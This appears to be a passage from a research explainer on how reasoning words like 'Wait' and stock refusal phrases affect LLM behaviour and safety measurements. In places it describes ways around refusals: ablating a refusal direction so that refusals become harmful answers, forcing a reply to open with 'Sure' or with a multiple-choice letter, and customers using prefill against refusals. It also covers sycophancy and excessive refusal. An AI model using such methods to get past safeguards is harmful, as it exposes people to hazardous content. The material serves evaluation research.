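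A third set of bans, by Hwang and colleagues, seems to contradict NoWait. They banned the words most associated with wrong answers in each model, and average accuracy on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH500 fell from 81.0% to 77.3% in a distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen and from 74.7% to 70.1% in QwQ-32B. But the banned words for QwQ-32B were "This", "If", "In", "The" and "Alternatively", and preventing a model from starting a sentence with "The" causes problems unrelated to hesitation. The distilled model's list did include "Wait", along with "But", "In" and "If". The distilled model's drop fits the idea that such models rely more on these words. So does the drop that Qian and colleagues found, since most of their models were also distilled.

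### Before and after the answer settles

Whether a "Wait" is useful may depend on when it comes. To study this, Hwang and colleagues interrupted a model's reasoning at many points and measured the probability it assigned to the correct answer when made to answer immediately. For an answer with several digits, they multiplied the digits' probabilities. In solutions that reached the correct answer, this probability typically jumped instead of rising smoothly. Hwang and colleagues placed the jump where the average of the next four measurements most exceeded the average of the previous four.

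They call a "wait" before the jump a *rethink* and one after it a *recall*. A typical rethink is "Wait, but actually …", where the model questions its current approach and tries another. A typical recall is "Wait, but let me double-check …", where the model has already found the answer and checks it. The "Wait" in the raspberry example would probably count as a rethink because the model reached the correct count only afterwards, even though the software added the "Wait" after the model had given an answer.

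This distinction could explain why both adding and banning the word often make so little difference. A ban removes both types, but if most of the removed words come after the model has found the answer, the solution gets shorter and the answer stays the same. The ban does harm only when the model is heading toward a wrong answer and fails to reconsider, which should happen more often on hard problems. That would explain why the smaller Qwen3 models lost more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which is easier.

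Adding "Wait" at the end, on the other hand, usually makes the model repeat itself, as DeepSeek-V3 did in Wu's tests, because most models stop once they have settled on an answer. The extra "Wait" gives the model another chance if its answer is wrong, but it may also lead it away from a correct one. Wu also found that s1-32B could still solve some problems when only the first third of its original output was kept.

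The same word can also be more useful in one model than in another. Hwang and colleagues compared the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen, which was trained on about 800,000 examples, with s1.1-32B, a model related to s1-32B that was trained on about 1,000. In solutions that reached the correct answer, s1.1-32B wrote about one and a half times as many rethinks. But the distilled Qwen's rethinks were about four times as likely to come shortly before a rise of more than 80 percentage points in the probability of the correct answer. s1.1-32B seems to have learned to write "Wait" from its smaller set of examples, but to have learned less well when to write it.

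None of this proves that a rethink causes the jump. The labels depend only on timing, so any "wait" before the jump counts as a rethink, even if a calculation between the two might have produced the same result without it. Hwang and colleagues say that testing causation would require intervening on individual "wait" tokens. A good way to do this would be to resample just before each one, with and without the word. The resampling results from *Thought Anchors* also suggest a causal effect, because changes of mind influenced the final answer more than most other sentences did, but they concern whole sentences and not the word that begins them.

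### When another word takes over

The word "Wait" may not be essential even if reconsidering is. Suppose that a model gives the following probabilities to the first words of a new paragraph, and that every option except "So" leads to a check of earlier work.

| First words | Leads to a check? | Normal probability | Probability with "Wait" banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | Yes | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Let me" | Yes | 0.2 | 0.4 |
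| "Actually" | Yes | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "So" | No | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The ban removes half the probability, so each remaining option becomes twice as likely. The chance of a check falls only from 80% to 60%, even though "Wait" normally began most checks. A longer list of banned words would reduce that chance further, but a model has many ways to start checking its work.

Wang and colleagues compared two solutions by Qwen3-32B to the same AMC problem, one written normally and one with words such as "wait" and "check" banned. In the normal solution, the model kept returning to points it had already covered and derived essentially the same algebra five times. With the words banned, it still noticed that one root of its equation wasn't a valid solution and discarded it, then checked its final numbers in both original equations. In this case the ban removed the repetition but not the useful checking, though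 a single example can't show how often that happens.

So the NoWait results show that models such as QwQ-32B can do without these particular words, but not that they can do without reflection. To test that, researchers would have to remove every passage that checks or revises earlier steps, however it begins, much as Macar and colleagues removed recurring thoughts from the blackmail reasoning.

Ding and colleagues also tried something between a ban and normal use. They trained their small model on solutions with and without the words, rewarding correct solutions without them and penalizing the words most in wrong solutions. Average accuracy rose to 47.9%, compared with 46.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 44.0% with the ban. The model used 5,162 tokens on average, more than the 4,234 with the ban but fewer than the original 6,105. Some of the gain came from the extra training,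 since ordinary reinforcement learning also raised accuracy. The rest would make sense if the words help in some places and waste tokens in others.

### Extra computation without useful words

A reasoning marker might also help by giving the model more positions at which to compute, regardless of what the word means. Filler tokens such as dots isolate this effect. In the experiments described earlier, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler tokens, but DeepSeek V3 did much better with them on small systems of equations. At least one large model can therefore use the extra positions.

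Filler adds a more limited kind of computation than written reasoning does. A model with 60 layers can process 100 dots at the same time as the question, and can use each position to compute a different part of the problem. But no chain of dependent steps can be longer than 60 layers, because the dots are fixed in advance and can't carry a result from the last layer back to the first. When the model writes 100 words of its own, each word depends on what the last layer computed and then becomes input to the first layer. A chain of steps can then pass through all 60 layers about 100 times, for a total of up to about 6,000 layers.

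A gain from dots must therefore come from processing that never appears in the text. The meaning of the dots can't explain it, and reading them doesn't show how the model reached its answer. A gain from "Wait" has more possible causes. The word may make the model look for a mistake, the text after it may contain new intermediate results, and the additional tokens may provide useful positions for computation. The position of "Wait" itself can hardly matter, because it is only one token, and in *Budget Internalization* each added "Wait" led to an average of at least 650 more.

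Muennighoff and colleagues' comparison is the best evidence on whether the added word matters or only the extra positions. When they blocked the end marker without adding a word, s1-32B did worse on two of the three tests than when it stopped normally. If extra positions were enough, this should also have helped. The choice of filler made little difference in Brauer and colleagues' addition task, but s1-32B seems to have needed a cue to make good use of the extra positions. The s1-32B comparison isn't exact, because the researchers didn't make the continuations the same length.

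The two kinds of experiment also differ in how much the model has already written when the tokens are added. Brauer and colleagues' model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so even meaningless tokens gave it extra processing. A reasoning model that is about to stop has usually written thousands of tokens already. For example, filler greatly improved DeepSeek-V3's answers to the equation problems, but in Wu's tests, where it had already written out a solution, a second "Wait" left its accuracy at 30%.

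## How stock phrases can mislead alignment measurements

Researchers rarely read every reply when they measure how often a model refuses. Many use a program to search for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the measured refusal rate can change when only the wording changes.

### Counting refusals by keyword

In their work on the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if a search found at least one phrase from a list that included "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The search didn't check whether a reply made sense or contained harmful material. Altering a model's activations could stop it from writing "I cannot" simply by reducing its output to nonsense, and nonsense without a listed phrase would count as a non-refusal. They therefore added a safety score, for which Llama Guard 2, a Meta model that detects harmful content, labelled each reply safe or unsafe. Using both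 scores distinguishes cases that would look the same on one score alone.

| Refusal phrase present? | Safety label | What the reply may be |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Safe | An ordinary refusal |
| Yes | Unsafe | An apology followed by harmful instructions |
| No | Safe | A refusal in other words, a harmless answer or nonsense |
| No | Unsafe | Harmful instructions |

The safety score doesn't help with harmless requests, because answering and refusing are both safe.

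Suppose a model gives 100 replies to harmful requests. It refuses with a stock phrase in 50, refuses without one in 8, apologizes and then complies in 10, and complies without a stock phrase in 32.

| | Stock phrase | No stock phrase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 50 | 8 | 58 |
| Complied | 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

A keyword search finds 60 refusals when the true number is 58. It wrongly counts 10 replies as refusals and misses 8 real ones, so 18 replies have the wrong label even though the total is off by only 2. Someone who checked only the total would think the search was very accurate. But it mislabels as refusals 10 of the 42 replies that complied (24%), and those are the ones a safety researcher most needs to find.

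The errors may not cancel in the next model. If retraining changed the wording of 25 of the 50 standard refusals and nothing else, the search would find only 35 refusals, and the model would look much less safe. In the data from Li and colleagues, apologies almost disappeared between GPT-4o and GPT-5.3, although the share of prompts refused rose. A search for apologies alone would have shown refusals falling from about 74% of replies to 4%. Most keyword lists also include "I can't", so this change would affect them less.

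The choice of keywords can also cause errors. *SLDR* (2026), a paper on protecting models from malicious fine-tuning, counts a reply as a refusal if it contains "can not", "cannot", "can't", "sorry", "it is not" or "it's important to" anywhere. This rule would count a recipe that says "it's important to preheat the oven" as a refusal. It would miss "I am unable to help with that", which is how the aligned Gemma-7B began nearly all its replies to harmful requests.

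Searching only the start of a reply avoids the problem with the recipe. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) does this, but its list includes "no,", which could also begin a direct answer such as "No, this comment isn't offensive".

*Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias, provides some evidence that the position of a stock phrase affects how reliably it indicates a refusal. One part of the study checked by hand all 67 replies that a phrase filter had flagged, and found that 63 (94%) were refusals. All 54 replies with the phrase at the start were refusals, compared with 9 of the 13 with it further on. Accuracy also differed between models. The filter flagged only one reply each from Gemma 3 and Mistral, and neither was a refusal. Because the check covered only flagged replies, it can't show how many refusals the filter missed.

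Other checks have compared keyword searches with human judgements on both flagged and unflagged replies. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), the search agreed with the majority of three people on 80% of 200 replies and counted more refusals than they did. The paper therefore treats its refusal rates as upper bounds. That is reasonable for the average, but a model that often refuses in words that aren't on the search list could have a higher true rate than the search finds.

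*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) tested refusal detectors on replies to 450 prompts from XSTest, a test for excessive refusal. Where human labelers reached a consensus, phrase matching agreed with them on 90.0% of replies, and WildGuard, a trained classifier, on 96.3%. Over the full set, WildGuard agreed with the majority label on 89.5%. The difficult replies asked for clarification or gave partial help after mentioning a limitation. A better classifier can't fully resolve these cases, because people also disagree about whether they are refusals.

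### Scoring the first token

Some researchers don't need a complete reply, because they calculate a score from the model's probabilities for the first token. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, used this method to study models that take spoken requests. These models attach a component that processes speech to an existing text model, and Foo and Lee wanted to know which part their refusals depend on. Their score is

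G = log Σ exp(zᵢ) over refusal openers − log Σ exp(zⱼ) over compliance openers

where z is the raw score the model gives each token. G equals the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two groups' total probabilities. If refusal openers have a total probability of 0.6 and compliance openers 0.03, the ratio is 20 and G is about 3.

In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing a direction associated with refusal from a middle layer of the text model lowered G by 7.10, but removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters the text model lowered it by only 0.013. The first token seems a good indicator of refusal for this model, since all 300 refusals in the saved replies began with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I".

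Foo and Lee nevertheless warn that G is only a proxy for what the model goes on to write. They compared its sign, positive for refusal and negative for compliance, with labels based on the full text of 180 replies. The sign matched the label for 81% of the replies, and for 97% of those where G was above 3 or below −3. It matched for only 70% of the 60 replies written after they removed the direction, when G was usually near zero.

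One possible reason is that an answer can begin with a word on neither list. Suppose "The" has a probability of 0.5, refusal openers 0.3 and compliance openers 0.1. G is then about 1.1, which suggests a refusal, even though the most likely first word is "The". This could easily happen with some models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) reports that 31.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's non-refusals on a set of knowledge questions began with "The", which is not on Foo and Lee's list.

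A large change in G can also have little effect on the replies. Foo and Lee removed a direction from the text component of four models and counted how many refusals became harmful answers.

| Model | G before | Change in G | Implied G after | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 6.85 | −7.10 | −0.25 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 4.08 | −5.56 | −1.48 | 49% |
| Ultravox | 13.12 | −7.69 | 5.43 | 10% |
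| DeSTA2.5 | 8.18 | −6.03 | 2.15 | 0% |

The changes are similar in size, but Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with higher scores, so their first tokens probably still favoured refusal afterwards. This explains much but not all of the difference between the models. DeSTA2.5 ended with a lower score than Ultravox but gave no harmful answers, and Voxtral ended with the lowest score but gave fewer harmful answers than Qwen. The final scores are also approximate, because they combine starting values and changes from separate runs.

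A reply's first token can be a misleading sign of refusal even when it begins most refusals and few other replies. In Epifantsev and colleagues' data, "I" or "As" began 94.4% of Qwen3-8B's refusals and only 0.8% of its other replies. The model refused in only 375 of 29,344 replies, so about 354 refusals and 232 other replies began with one of these words. About 40% of the replies that began with "I" or "As" were therefore not refusals. The 94.4% may also be too high, because the researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which makes refusals that begin with "I" easier to find.

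### When the first token is a multiple-choice answer

First-token scores are also common in multiple-choice tests, where researchers take the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's choice. This works badly when the model is likely to start with a word like "Sure". Suppose "Sure" has a probability of 0.9, "C" 0.05 and "A" 0.02. The test records C, but the model would probably have written "Sure" and might then have chosen A. The test can also be wrong when the model does start with a letter, because the letter may not be its answer. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", where "A" is just the first word of the sentence.

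*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared first-token choices with written answers in six open models from the Llama-2 and Mistral families. On 414 questions about public issues, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals caused part of the mismatch, but a considerable amount remained without them.

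The mismatch also affected tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects, the smaller Llama-2 scored 41.0% on its written answers but 34.9% on its first tokens, so the first-token score understated its knowledge. In one subject, moral scenarios, the model refused every question in writing, but the first-token method still recorded an answer to each.

Asking the model to begin with a letter usually reduced the mismatch, but it also changed the behaviour the test was measuring. Five of the six models refused opinion questions most often under the least restrictive instruction, which was only to select an option.

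Epifantsev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on 3,668 multiple-choice questions that test for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and also asked the same questions without the answer options. The models almost never refused in multiple-choice form, even on questions that Llama refused in most of its ten open-ended attempts. In multiple-choice form, Llama also answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones it never refused in open-ended form.

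Telling the model to reply with only a letter had more effect than giving it the options. On 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of the refusal opener "I" was about 0.5 when the prompt included the options without this instruction. Adding the instruction reduced that probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75. Three wordings gave similar results.

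Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the model's process for selecting a letter competes with refusal. They disabled the ten attention heads (small components within the layers) that most favoured the answer letters, and the probability of "I" rose from just under 1% to about 5% in Llama. Disabling randomly chosen heads had little effect. This supports their explanation, but 5% is far below the 50% Llama gave "I" without the format instruction, and the same intervention didn't bring refusal back in Qwen.

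The models may still have recognized the questions as hazardous and simply followed the instruction to write one letter. Llama's activations pointed less strongly in the refusal direction in the multiple-choice format, but Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, so this result doesn't show that Llama stopped recognizing the hazard.

A high multiple-choice score therefore shows that a model has hazardous knowledge, but not whether it would share that knowledge with someone who asked an ordinary question. Two models with the same score could refuse open-ended versions of the questions at very different rates, and safety training could make a model refuse more often without changing its score. Epifantsev and colleagues recommend reporting both formats. Comparing them requires care because the study measured refusal differently in each. It counted any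 first token other than A, B, C or D as a refusal in the multiple-choice format, and searched for refusal phrases in the open-ended one.

### Holding an answer while apologizing for it

Tests of sycophancy often record only whether a model changes its answer after a challenge. Alnasser and colleagues call this "flip-or-hold" scoring and argue that it groups different behaviours together. A model that says "I apologize, the capital of the UK is in fact London" gets the same score as one that politely explains why the user is wrong. Counting apologies instead would wrongly treat the first model as having given in.

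Their flip rate depends heavily on how replies are scored. About 19% of all replies apologized but kept the claim, so nearly three in ten of the replies that held came with an apology. A flip-or-hold score also has to count softened claims as either held, which gives a flip rate of 16.6%, or changed, which gives 35.0%.

Some replies keep the original advice but refer the user to someone else for a final answer. Alnasser and colleagues found that models deferred to an outside expert or source in 57.3% of replies about health advice, compared with 5.7% of replies to factual questions across all subjects. Scoring the claim, the apology and this deference separately would show whether a model is conceding the point, trying to placate the user or recommending a better source. Evaluators would still need to check whether the user's challenge was correct, because a model that corrects a wrong answer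 is not being sycophantic.

### Refusals that don't look like refusals

Keyword scores work best when a model either refuses in standard words or answers fully, but developers are moving away from this pattern. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that OpenAI traditionally trained ChatGPT's models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the user's intent. They argue that this works for openly malicious requests but is unreliable when the intent is unclear. In biology, for example, a general answer may be safe even when a detailed one could help someone cause harm.

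OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework. The user could be planning a display or building explosives. Starting with GPT-5, OpenAI trained its models to be as helpful as possible within safety limits, and focused the training on whether the output is safe.

A reply to the firework question might explain ignition in general terms and leave out the figures. A keyword search would count this reply as a refusal if it included "I can't give exact values", but as compliance if it left out the figures without comment, even though the user would receive the same information. Such replies are already common among models from several developers. In Li and colleagues' data, 39% of refusals provided a safer alternative, such as information or resources, and 55% offered to help with something else.

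Some refusals contain no words from the model. In 2% of cases, Li and colleagues got an error from a safety filter instead of a reply. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that when Fable 5.1's safety classifiers decline a request, the software receives a code marking a refusal and can send the request to another model. A researcher who saved only the text might miss the refusal or attribute the other model's reply to Fable 5.1.

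### Whether removing a phrase changes behaviour

Developers' advice mostly treats stock openers as unwanted text. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests telling the model to respond directly and to avoid openers such as "Here is" and "Based on". If one still appears, the guide recommends removing it afterwards.

Removing an opener from a finished reply can't change the rest of that reply, though it could affect the next one if the edited version becomes part of the conversation. But an instruction to avoid the opener applies before the model starts to write, so it could change the content as well as the wording.

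Suppose a model begins its replies to a risky request with "I'm sorry" 60% of the time, "I can't" 25% and "Sure" 15%. It refuses 99% of the time after "I'm sorry" or "I can't" and 10% of the time after "Sure", so its overall refusal rate is about 86%. If the software bans "I'm sorry" and the other probabilities rise in proportion, "I can't" becomes 62.5% likely and "Sure" 37.5%. The refusal rate falls to about 66%, even though the model was just as likely to refuse after "I can't" as after "I'm sorry". If training instead moves all of the apology's probability to "I can't", the refusal rate stays at about 86%.

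Whether removing a phrase is harmless depends on what replaces it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newer models still refuse with hardly any apologies, but they also had other training, so simply banning a phrase might be less safe. A developer would need to compare complete replies before and after the change, even though the superficial alignment hypothesis might suggest that such words are only style. A keyword score would be a poor way to compare them, because it would fall when the phrase disappeared even if the model refused just as often.

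### Who can still force an opener

Forcing a closed model's opener requires the developer's cooperation. Anthropic once encouraged its customers to force openers. Its *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* called this a "powerful technique" for skipping introductions and controlling the format of a reply.

According to Anthropic's current guide, Claude Mythos Preview and models from Claude 4.6 onwards reject requests that include a forced opener, while earlier models still accept them. Anthropic says it made the change because newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of the technique unnecessary. The restriction also removes an easy way to make a model start with "Sure".

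According to Anthropic's guide, customers had used forced openers to get around unnecessary refusals. Anthropic now recommends clear instructions instead. This is informal evidence that openers affected refusals in a commercial product, but Anthropic gives no figures.

Outside researchers can still include earlier assistant messages in a conversation with the newer models. This lets them test how an apology in one reply affects the next, but not how it affects the rest of the same reply. They could also ask for a particular opener, although the request itself might change the model's behaviour. Sampling many natural replies is less useful with Fable 5.1 because users can't turn off its reasoning, which can influence both the opener and the answer. Researchers can still force openers on open models, but they would need Anthropic's help to run a direct test on the newest Claude models.
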